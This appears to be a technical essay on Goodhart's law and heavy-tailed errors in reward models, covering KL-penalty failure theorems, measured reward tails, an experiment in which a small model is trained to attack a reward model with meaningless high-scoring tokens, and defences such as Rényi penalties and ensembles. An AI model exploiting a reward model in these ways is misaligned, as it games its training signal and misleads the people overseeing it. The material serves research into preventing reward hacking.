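The 2023 theorems also cover what rejection means for an optimiser, which the statisticians hadn't asked. In the Bayesian literature, rejection is usually welcome because it keeps a bad reading from misleading the analyst. The same mathematics is a problem for an optimiser, because it chose the outcome for its high score, and a rejected score contains almost no evidence that the choice was good. Knowing the correct posterior doesn't help if the only outcomes available have extreme scores.

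### Priority and influence

Kwa and Thomas seem to have found their results independently of the Bayesian work. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* takes most of its notation and several lemmas from *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, a textbook by Foss, Korshunov and Zachary. It notes that the book contains many similar results, but that Kwa and Thomas hadn't seen their own elsewhere in the literature. The 2024 paper's 20 references include Foss and colleagues and a blog post by Wierman on the catastrophe principle, but nothing by Dawid or O'Hagan and no other work on Bayesian outlier rejection.

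The earlier result closest in method is probably Andrade and Omey's 2012 theorem on errors with a subexponential density. They didn't treat the posterior mean, so Theorem 5 does not follow from their paper alone. Desgagné and Angers had treated the mean in 2007, under different conditions on the tails.

Insurance mathematicians had also studied the selected mean. An insurer with several lines of business holds capital against an extreme total loss and has to divide it among the lines. One method assigns each line capital equal to its expected loss given that the total exceeds a high threshold. This is E[V | U ≥ t], where V is the line's loss and U is the total. *Asymptotics for Composition* describes the method as widely used by academics and practitioners.

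Asimit, Furman and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotics for risk capital allocations based on Conditional Tail Expectation*, found that for extreme losses this charge becomes proportional to the value-at-risk, which is the threshold. The power-law model gives the same pattern when V and X have equally heavy tails, because each then accounts for a fixed share of the extreme totals. Theorem 5 covers the opposite case, where one line has a much thinner tail and its charge returns to its ordinary expected loss.

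Other actuarial papers study the expected loss of one participant given the exact total, which corresponds to the posterior mean E[V | U = u]. *Large-Loss Behavior of Conditional Mean Risk Sharing* (Denuit and Robert) shows that each participant's share of a pool's losses need not grow in proportion to the total when the total is large, because one participant's losses may dominate the rest. *Conditional expectations given the sum of independent random variables* (Denuit, Ortega-Jiménez and Robert, 2025) uses power-law-like densities to show that a larger total can lower the expected contribution of one part. The Cauchy example shows the same rise and fall for a single reading, where the unknown parts are a true value and an error instead of insurance losses.

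## A language model trained against a reward model

Training a language model against a reward model can change how often each outcome occurs. By contrast, an analyst interprets an existing reading, and an optimiser with a threshold filters a fixed supply of outcomes.

Developers start from a base model, which gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. Training makes responses with high reward-model scores more probable. Unchecked, this could push the model towards strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and train the model to maximise

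E[U] − β × KL

Here KL is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the trained model's responses, measured in nats. A response that has become ten times as probable counts as log 10, or about 2.3 nats, in this average each time the model produces it. The number β is the penalty per nat. Some developers adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target.

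### A high average score at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues proved that this KL penalty can fail completely if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed. They showed (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

To build it, choose a number c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scale down the probability of all other scores to make room. Every score above t is worth at least t, so together they add at least (c/t) × t = c to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

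(c/t) × log[(c/t)/P(U > t)]

The first factor shrinks as 1/t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product tends to zero. For an exponential distribution, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the product approaches a constant. For a normal distribution, the logarithm grows as t², so the product increases without limit.

The table gives the KL divergence for the three distributions from the first section, with c = 10. The mean rises by about 10 for the normal and exponential distributions and by about 20 for the power law, because its scores above t average 2t.

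| Threshold t | KL cost, normal | KL cost, exponential | KL cost, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 9.7 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 9.9 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |

There are ways to raise a light-tailed mean with less KL divergence, but raising it by 10 still takes at least 7.6 nats for the exponential and 50 for the normal. Theorem 2 generalises this. If the scores are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

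Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions of scores to language models. A model writes by adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to the text so far, and the score depends only on the finished text. Any target distribution over whole responses can therefore be produced by some set of next-token probabilities. With the power law and t = 10,000, the resulting model behaves like the base model in 999 responses out of 1,000, and the remaining response has an enormous score.

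The true value of the responses hardly changes. If V is standard normal under the base model, a divergence of d nats can raise or lower its mean by at most √(2d), which is about 0.15 when d is 0.011. This limit holds even if the error is not independent of V.

These theorems show that such a model exists, but training may not find it. When scores are heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no maximum for any β, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence will both grow, which leaves room for the true value to rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Suppose rare, extreme scores already contribute 1,000 points to the average. Making them 0.1% more frequent then adds as much as improving every response by one point, so there is little reason to use any of the limited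 divergence to improve quality.

Training works much better when the error has light tails and is independent of V. The best model multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β) and V and X are independent, the distribution of V changes exactly as it would without any error. If V is normal with variance τ² and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, the mean of V rises by τ²/β. The error adds to the divergence but doesn't reduce the gain in V at a given β. More generally, Theorem 4 states that if V has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as β falls to zero.

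### A fixed reading and a movable distribution

In Dawid's theorem, the distributions of true values and errors are fixed. Selecting outcomes above a threshold changes the distribution, but the result has a large KL divergence from the original. Under the power law, accepting only scores above 10,000 gives a divergence of log(10⁸), or 18.4 nats. The model in Theorem 1 draws from the same extreme outcomes in one response out of 1,000, which gives a divergence of only 0.011 nats.

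This model changes the probability of a response according to its score alone, so V has the same distribution at each score as before training. Its expected true value is

(c/t) × E[V | U > t] + (1 − c/t) × E[V | U ≤ t]

The earlier theorems about selection still describe the first expectation, but the optimiser now chooses the weights. This matters when the tail of V is only slightly thinner than the tail of X. In the earlier power-law example, with exponents of 2.5 for V and 2 for X, outcomes above a threshold of 10,000 had an average true value of 167. With a weight of 10/10,000, they add only about 0.17 to the expected true value, and this contribution shrinks to zero as t grows. The true value can therefore stay at its baseline even when selection by a threshold would increase it without limit. Unlike Theorem 5, this result doesn't require the tails to differ by more than one power.

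Real training doesn't reweight responses by score alone. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates confident answers. Training may make the model more confident in all its answers, so a given score then implies a different quality than before. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the 2023 post whose appendix gave the first proofs, acknowledges that training algorithms favour some solutions over others, so optimisation isn't the same as conditioning on a high score. It also cites a finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that, for the same amount of optimisation, reinforcement learning moves much further from the base model in KL divergence than picking the best of several responses does.

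### Measured tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, are heavy-tailed. They used these to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

The scores were mostly light-tailed. The small model's scores for random text were approximately normal, and so were Starling's scores for text Llama wrote. Starling's scores for random text had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution, but the data were also consistent with a light-tailed one. The result for Llama's text is more relevant because the theorem concerns the scores of text the base model writes.

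A sample of 16,000 responses would probably not reveal a flaw that only one response in a million triggers, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary responses, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about e^(−1,340). A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.019 in average score. (The paper gives a gain of 0.026, which doesn't match its other figures.) Theorem 1, by contrast, describes an enormous gain from very little KL divergence. Such a gain could still exist elsewhere, because the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

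There are only finitely many responses of limited length, so the scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well up to very large values.

The measurements are also of U, whereas the theorems about selection depend on X. If V and X are independent, a light-tailed U implies that the right tail of X is light, because a heavy-tailed error would make U heavy-tailed too. If they are dependent, large errors could cancel large true values, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

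More recent evidence suggests that training can produce a heavier tail. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that scores from common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to attack the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. The attack passes token numbers to the reward model without turning them into text, so the language model can find meaningless sequences that score highly. With a KL penalty, the scores developed an upper tail heavier than a normal distribution's. As training continued, the scores kept rising, but a second reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell.

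This shows that scores for ordinary text are a poor guide to what an optimiser will find. It doesn't show that the conditions of Theorem 1 hold, because a tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be light, and these scores came from a model in training, not from the base model.

### The 2026 bounds

Zhang and colleagues also proved limits on how far training can raise a heavy-tailed score. Their results cover tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to a change of scale. The exponent θ works like b in the exponential power family, so values below 1 allow heavy tails. The theorems don't cover the Pareto or Student t distributions, whose power-law tails fall more slowly.

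They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1. It is

[1/(α − 1)] × log E₀[(new probability/old probability)^α]

where E₀ is an average over the base model's responses. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, but for larger α it penalises large probability ratios more heavily. In the table's power-law example, the model with t = 10,000 makes extreme scores 100,000 times as probable. The KL divergence counts only the logarithm of that ratio, 11.5, and only in one response out of 1,000. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 nats at all three thresholds in the table, so the gain is no longer nearly free.

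If the Rényi divergence is D, their theorem limits the increase in the average score to

s × [2^(1/θ) × (D + k)^(1/θ) + 2]

where s measures the spread of the base model's scores and k is a constant that depends on α and θ. A fixed limit on D therefore also limits the average score. The bound is loose for small changes, because it doesn't fall to zero when D does. And it applies only to U. A model could stay within it and still gain nothing in true value.

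They found a similar limit for choosing the best of n responses. The expected winning score grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, raising n from 100 to 10,000 quadruples this quantity. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as probable as before, so it can't exploit the tail as in Theorem 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. Their conclusion holds for runaway scores, but a winner with a moderately inflated score can still have an ordinary true value, as in the earlier simulations with heavy-tailed errors.

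To test Rényi penalties, they raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, which makes the tail heavier without changing the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores. With a KL penalty, the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. But all the runs used β = 1, and the Rényi divergence of these orders is at least as large as the KL divergence for any given change to the model, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

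### Errors that depend on the true value

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality eventually falls when a language model is trained hard against a small reward model. This is puzzling if reward models have light-tailed errors, since Theorem 4 implies that such errors are harmless when they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent.

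The assumption that quality and error are independent is hard to defend in general. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar cases, and it may fail in unfamiliar ones for reasons other than random noise. A judge who is good at rating honest proposals may be badly wrong about one written to manipulate them. The best case for independence is that separate features could drive quality and error. A sound argument and an optimistic tone both raise a proposal's rating, but only the argument makes the proposal better, and the two might have little to do with each other.

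According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, more ambitious plans probably vary more in their true value and are harder to evaluate, so their errors vary more too. Dependence between value and error can also help, since a formal proof may be both excellent work and very easy to check.

Light-tailed errors can be unsafe even if they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The table compares the expected true value of outcomes that pass a threshold in this example with the expected true value when every outcome has the variance-4 error.

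| Threshold t | Error only when V is between −1 and 1 | Same error for every V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.05 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

Removing the error from the best outcomes makes selection much less effective. To score 10, an outcome with no error needs a true value of 10, which is practically impossible. An outcome with a true value of 1 needs an error of 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, which is rare but far more likely. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the selected outcomes' average true value, but the limit is actually 1, because among outcomes with errors, those with true values just below 1 need the smallest errors to score highly. With either limit the gain is bounded, whereas under the theorem for independent errors it would grow indefinitely.

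Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work through two further cases of dependence. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with variances τ² and σ² and covariance C. For a high threshold t,

E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ t × (τ² + C)/(τ² + σ² + 2C)

They assume that V varies more than the error, which guarantees that this fraction is positive. The true value then grows without limit, as it does under independence. Without that assumption, selecting for high scores can lower the true value. If τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and C = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra unit of score lowers the expected true value by 0.25. This happens because high scores then come mainly from large errors, which tend to accompany low true values.

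In the second case, V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when V is small. With the scale set to 1, the probability that X exceeds x is 1/x^k, and the expected true value of the selected outcomes falls as 1/t^k, where t is the selection threshold. If k = 2 and the threshold is 100, the expected true value is about 0.0001, compared with 1 for random outcomes. This loss requires the error to depend on V, because with independent errors the selected outcomes are never worse on average than random ones.

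Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise that the true value falls faster when the error's tail is thinner (when k is larger). This is because they measure optimisation by the threshold. A threshold of 100 accepts one outcome in 10,000 if k = 2 but only one in a million if k = 3. If an optimiser instead accepts the highest-scoring one in 10,000 outcomes, the expected true value is about 0.0001 for any k.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that harmful cases like this are plausibly the default for strongly optimised AI systems, because the favourable cases require narrow conditions. That claim remains a judgement, since two worked examples can't establish how common each kind of dependence is. Their claim that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance has better support, because the threshold at which the true value peaks depends on how V and X behave together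 in the tails, where there are hardly any observations.

Bayesian work on conflict offers a partial counterpart. Dawid's theorem assumes that the error has the same distribution for every true value. The clinical-trial theorem of Fúquene and colleagues doesn't need an independent error, but it concerns rejection of the prior, not of the reading. The most useful result here is probably the one on unknown scales, in which multiplying the scale of a Student t error by s makes a huge error s^ν times as likely, where ν is the degrees of freedom. If the scale s(v) depends on the true value, this factor stays in the posterior. For a prior with thin enough tails and a scale that doesn't change too quickly, the posterior after a very large reading tends to

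g(v) × s(v)^ν

rescaled to have a total probability of one. The analyst ignores the size of the reading but still learns from the fact that a huge error occurred.

For example, let V be standard normal and let the error be Cauchy with scale e^(v/2), so that better outcomes are harder to measure. After a very large reading, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1. By the averaging argument, outcomes selected with a very high threshold also have a mean of 0.5, so selection still produces some gain even though the error is heavy-tailed. If the scale is e^(−v/2) instead, better outcomes are easier to measure and the mean is −0.5, which is worse than choosing at random.

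## Treating the reward itself as uncertain

If a very high score can be evidence of a lower true value, a system could rank outcomes by their expected true value given the score, E[V | U], instead of by the score U. The order stays the same if all the errors come from one log-concave distribution, but it can change if errors are heavy-tailed, or usually small but occasionally enormous.

### A score of 5 beats a score of 8

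Suppose V is standard normal. In 99 cases out of 100, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the remaining case the measurement is broken, and the error has a standard deviation of 100.

| Score U | Probability that the measurement is broken | Expected V | Posterior variance of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.98 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 6.9% | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 54% | 1.39 | 3.01 |
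| 8 | 99.9% | 0.004 | 1.01 |

To get the row for a score of 5, compare how often sound and broken measurements produce that score. Sound scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, and broken ones have variance 1 + 10,000 = 10,001. Leaving out a constant that both densities share, the two weights are

sound: 0.99 × e^(−25/4)/√2 = 0.00135

broken: 0.01 × e^(−25/20,002)/√10,001 = 0.00010

The measurement is therefore sound with probability 0.00135/0.00145, or 93.1%. A score of 5 implies an expected true value of 2.5 if the measurement is sound and 5/10,001, which is almost zero, if it is broken. The overall expected true value is the weighted average, 0.931 × 2.5 = 2.33.

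Among 1,000 outcomes, about ten have broken measurements, and one of those almost always has the highest score. Picking the outcome with the highest score therefore gives an expected true value of only about 0.03, while picking the one with the highest value of this estimate, E[V | U], gives about 2.2. Knowing which measurements were broken would raise that only to about 2.3.

In the limit, this error is light-tailed, like the earlier mixtures of two normal distributions. The estimate starts to rise again at a score of about 9, and it exceeds its value at a score of 5 once the score passes 23,000. But a score of 23,000 is 230 standard deviations out even for a broken measurement, so the error acts like a heavy-tailed one over any range the optimiser will reach.

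### Whether Bayesian updating defeats Goodhart's law

The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that Goodhart's law mostly stops being a problem if an agent maximises expected value and represents all its uncertainty about what people want. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* gives an example with 1,005 quantities, of which people care about 105. The agent knows five of these but can't tell which of the other 1,000 quantities make up the remaining 100. It has a budget of 1,000 for increasing the 1,005 quantities, with diminishing returns.

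An agent that considers only the five known quantities spends 200 on each, which raises each to about 14 and leaves the rest at zero. If each quantity grows as the square root of the spending on it, which fits these figures, the quantities people care about add up to 71. An agent that accounts for each unknown quantity's 10% chance of mattering spends a third of the budget on the known five, and the expected total rises to 122.

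Armstrong applies the same idea to safety rules in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). If designers penalise a robot for running over a baby, it avoids the baby and drives over vases instead. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the penalty as one example of what people value, and estimate how many other objects matter too. It could also correct for its designers' overconfidence. If they raise their estimate of the share of objects that matter from one in twelve to one in nine and then one in six, the robot can extrapolate and start from one in three.

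Uncertainty alone does not stop an agent from maximising its score, as Armstrong showed later in 2019. In *All I know is Goodhart*, the true value is as likely to lie a given distance above the score as below it. The possible errors cancel on average, so the agent still maximises the score. A statistician with a flat prior and a symmetric error would be in the same position. The agent needs information that breaks the symmetry, such as the knowledge that maximising a proxy usually turns out worse than some default behaviour.

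Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the simplest form of Goodhart's law, which is essentially the optimizer's curse. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a June 2019 reply to Armstrong. The posterior mean removes predictable disappointment only if the prior is correct, and an agent can keep collecting evidence of a systematic bias without ever correcting it.

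In the worked example, suppose that one measurement in 100 is broken, as before, but the agent assumes it is one in a million. Its estimates now peak at a score of about 7.7. With 100,000 outcomes to choose from, it usually finds one with a score close to that and estimates the true value at 3.7, when the correct figure is about 0.01. The agent will keep making the same estimate however many times it fails, unless it treats the fault rate as unknown and so can learn from the failures.

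Demski's preferred remedy is calibration, in which the agent compares its past estimates with the results and corrects any consistent gap. If outcomes with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated agent lowers those estimates and may choose something else. However, calibration needs a record of similar cases, so it offers little protection at extremes the agent has rarely or never seen.

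Demski's other main objection is that if optimising one slightly wrong goal is dangerous, it isn't obvious why optimising a weighted average of several should be safe. Suppose the correct goal has a weight of 20% and the other candidates share 80%. One plan scores 0.7 under every candidate. Another scores 1 under all the wrong ones and 0 under the correct one. The second plan has the higher expected score, 0.8 against 0.7, so the agent chooses it and achieves nothing of real value. In the worst case, only a goal with more than half the weight is sure to affect the agent's choice.

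Armstrong replied that this worst case requires value to be roughly proportional to the resources spent. Suppose an optimiser splits one budget between two goals weighted 10% and 90%. The 10% goal gets nothing if value is proportional to spending, but if value grows with the square root of spending, it gets 1.2% of the budget, enough for 11% of its maximum value. Demski agreed that such assumptions help but doubted that they solve the whole problem, since a strong optimiser searches for unusual plans that happen to score highly on many candidate goals.

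By 2021 the two positions had moved closer. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong accepts that the problem remains whenever the agent's model leaves out a variable that matters. But he prefers a Bayesian average to a worst-case rule, because the average can include any good reason for caution. If there were a trillion trillion ways for something to go wrong and only one of them mattered, an agent following a worst-case rule would sacrifice almost anything to avoid each of them.

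The *AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, examines the same question with independent errors. It shows that if the agent's beliefs are correct, its estimate for the outcome it picks is right on average, in line with Dawid's argument about selection. In one example, the error is normal and its standard deviation follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The density of a large error x then falls roughly as e^(−1.5 × (x/0.3)^(2/3)). This tail is heavy, so the expected true value eventually falls back to the prior mean, as Dawid's theorem implies.

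The team concluded that Bayesian reasoning can avoid Goodhart's law in this sense, but that the problem returns if the agent's beliefs are wrong. An agent that maximises a flawed estimate of E[V | U] is again maximising a proxy. Adding another layer of uncertainty about the estimate probably doesn't help much, because the estimate should already include everything the agent knows.

Armstrong and Demski seem to disagree more about how good a prior anyone can write down than about the mathematics. Correct beliefs prevent systematic overestimates, but, as in the 2023 theorems, they can't produce good outcomes if the score contains little information about which outcomes are good.

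### Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design treats a reward function written by a person as a reading of what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and usually wrote a function that works well there. The probability of writing a given proxy is proportional to

e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

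where β measures how good the designer is at the task.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt paths to grass and forgets that lava might exist. The training maps contain no lava, while the test maps are 5% lava. The weight on lava could not affect the robot's behaviour in training, so the likelihood is the same for every possible weight, and the posterior for that weight equals the prior. This resembles outlier rejection, except that the proxy's weight on lava is ignored because it contains no information, whether or not it is extreme.

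A robot that planned cautiously using this posterior entered lava much less often than one that optimized the proxy reward as written. Both robots did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The robot was cautious because it drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. Bayes' theorem alone would not have made it cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as maximising their average, so the uncertainty has no effect on the plan. If the prior mean for lava is zero, a robot that maximises expected reward drives through it. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

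The exponential model also limits how much the robot can learn from one proxy. If the features of the environment are bounded, so is the slope of the log likelihood. With a normal prior, a single proxy can then shift the estimated weights by at most a fixed amount. A single reading with double-exponential error has a similarly bounded effect on an estimate.

### Bayesian reward models and ensembles

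Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person says which of two responses is better. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. This is equivalent to adding a logistic error to d. The logistic distribution has exponential tails, so one wrong label has bounded influence, like a reading with double-exponential error.

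Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, add uncertainty estimates to a reward model after training. They fit a normal distribution around the trained values of a small set of adjustable weights, which gives a normal distribution for each response's reward. Its variance tends to be larger for responses unlike the training data. They subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from each response's score.

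This distribution is centred on the ordinary reward model's score, so ranking by the posterior mean would change nothing, and the whole benefit comes from the penalty. In their example of severe overoptimisation, a reward model gave a score of 7.1 to an answer that had degenerated into repeated phrases about quality and integrity. A larger "gold" reward model, which stands in for human judgement in such experiments, scored it −0.9. When they used the ordinary reward model to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. The penalty considerably reduced this problem.

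An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data, each from a different random starting point. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

When used to pick the best of many responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when 25% of the labels were deliberately reversed. With the reversed labels, the average still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules didn't. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

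Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior for V with a worse distribution but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. A response's effective reward is then

−β × log E[e^(−V/β)]

As β grows, this approaches the average of V, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest possible value of V. If V is normal, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

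The normal version can be badly wrong when the scores are not normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten models score a response 1 and two score it −1. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the normal version gives 0.28. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the normal version gives −2.6, far below the lowest score any model gave.

Hahami and colleagues also show that without an adversary, a standard probabilistic reading of the training objective turns the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. For a normally distributed V, the effective reward is the mean plus the variance divided by 2β. Pessimism in these methods is therefore an extra choice, as it was in inverse reward design.

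| Method | Use of uncertainty | Error distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Plans for the worst sampled reward function | Exponential in the true value lost during training |
| Yang and colleagues | Subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation or variance | Logistic errors in comparisons, normal posterior for the reward |
| Ensemble average | None beyond averaging | No particular shape |
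| Lowest score in the ensemble | Assumes the worst | Any shape, if at least one model doesn't overrate the response |
| Ensemble average minus variance | Penalises disagreement | Normal |

Other recent methods mostly improve the estimate of uncertainty or remove specific biases. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features lie far from those of ordinary responses, relative to how much those features usually vary. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) updates a conjugate posterior from a few demonstrations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from a few non-negative factors to suppress biases such as a preference for long answers.

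### Where heavy-tailed errors appear

None of the methods in the table assumes a heavy-tailed error, and the formula of Hahami and colleagues can't handle one. If V has a power-law lower tail, E[e^(−V/β)] is infinite for every β, so all such responses get an effective reward of minus infinity and the system can't rank them. They suggest using quantiles instead, for example the average over the worst few per cent of the distribution, but they report no experiments.

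Two papers test methods under heavy-tailed errors, but neither system has a posterior based on a heavy-tailed distribution. Besides raising scores to a high power, Zhang and colleagues added heavy-tailed Weibull noise with shape parameters from 0.2 to 0.5. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the gold score kept rising with the proxy at every noise level. *ADPO* (2025) tests a method for learning from preferences under Cauchy noise, and under normal noise in which up to 20% of the rewards are outliers.

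Statisticians and computer scientists have gone further with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) notes that most work assumes noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, although real noise often has heavier tails. In the simulations of *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025), a standard method did much worse when the noise followed a Student t distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom. A method based on Huber regression, which corresponds to an error density with a normal centre and exponential tails, did well with both t and normal noise. A third method, which cuts off large rewards, lost useful data when the noise was normal.

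These results don't easily apply to reward models. In a bandit problem the noise is new each time, so a learner can average it away by trying the same option repeatedly. A reward model that overrates a response will usually overrate it every time, so scoring the response repeatedly doesn't average out the error.

*Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) recommends the Student t as the default error distribution for Bayesian neural networks when the shape of the noise is unknown, and finds that the normal distribution remains suitable for small samples with nearly normal noise. Using the Student t to train a reward model on numerical ratings would protect it from bad ratings in the training data, but would not by itself stop the finished model from giving a high score to a strange response that nobody rated.

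### Ordinary data and the optimiser's tail

Developers who try to learn the tail of the error from data, instead of assuming it, can miss rare faults. Suppose they check 1,000 typical outcomes and find no broken measurements. The true rate of faults could still be as high as 0.3%, since a rate that high would produce a clean sample about one time in 20. If an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 outcomes, up to 30 of them may have broken measurements. With errors as large as in the worked example, one of those 30 almost certainly has the highest score.

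Developers therefore need to check several times N outcomes to rule out faults that occur once in N. An optimiser can search far more outcomes than developers can check, because generating and scoring an outcome takes much less effort than checking one. Reinforcement learning widens this gap, because it can turn a kind of response that the original model almost never produced into a common one. The *AISC team report* notes that the best actions usually lie away from the region where designers have much data, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior for those actions.

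Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, true values are independent and normal with standard deviation τ. Developers have M comparisons, and each response is relevant to a prompt with probability p. For a KL divergence of at most K nats from the base model, the expected gain in true value is at most

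τ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

No method of fitting the reward model can exceed this limit, which grows very slowly with the amount of data. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it only from 3.9τ to 5.4τ. Moving further from the base model than about log(pM) nats does not raise the limit. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in performance.

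The second part of the limit exists because a response that appears in no comparison keeps its prior expected value, whatever score the reward model gives it. The exact formula depends on true values being normally distributed, so it wouldn't apply if a few responses were enormously better than the rest.

### What statistical practice suggests

Ordinary data don't determine the tails, so designers have to choose them. A reasonable way to do this is to adapt the what-if question from clinical trials and ask whether a response that scores far above anything people have checked is more likely to be extraordinary or to have the wrong score. Most designers would probably suspect the score of a persuasive essay but believe the score of a mathematical proof that a computer has verified. Either judgment will sometimes be wrong. In the worked example, a response with a true value of 6 and an accurate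 measurement would get an estimate of only 1.4, so a system built to discount extreme scores will miss some real breakthroughs.

Designers can also give each source of feedback its own unknown error scale, as de Finetti did for separate readings. If human ratings, automated tests and a reward model disagree about a response, the system can then discount one of them without discounting the others. This works only if the sources fail independently. Suppose each of five reward models overrates one response in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate the same response once in ten billion. If they all learned the same mistake from the same labels, all five overrate the same one response in 100. An optimiser can easily find such responses, and the models won't disagree about them, so the system can't detect the mistake by comparing their scores.

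A variance estimate is not enough to resolve the extreme cases. According to Hahami and colleagues, a variance estimated from five reward models is typically off by about 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 200 models. Even the exact variance can mislead. In the worked example, the posterior variance is 0.93 at a score of 5 and 1.01 at a score of 8, so a variance penalty would treat a good outcome and a broken measurement almost the same. The variance peaks near a score of 6, the point of indecision that O'Hagan described.

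Rejecting a score also makes the system fall back on its prior, which must then be right for the outcome in question. An analyst who rejected the score of 7.1 in the example from Yang and colleagues would use the average quality of ordinary answers instead, but text that repeats the same few words is much worse than an ordinary answer. This is a harmful case of the dependence between error and true value described earlier. A separate, lower prior for responses unlike the training data would help, but designers have little evidence for setting it.

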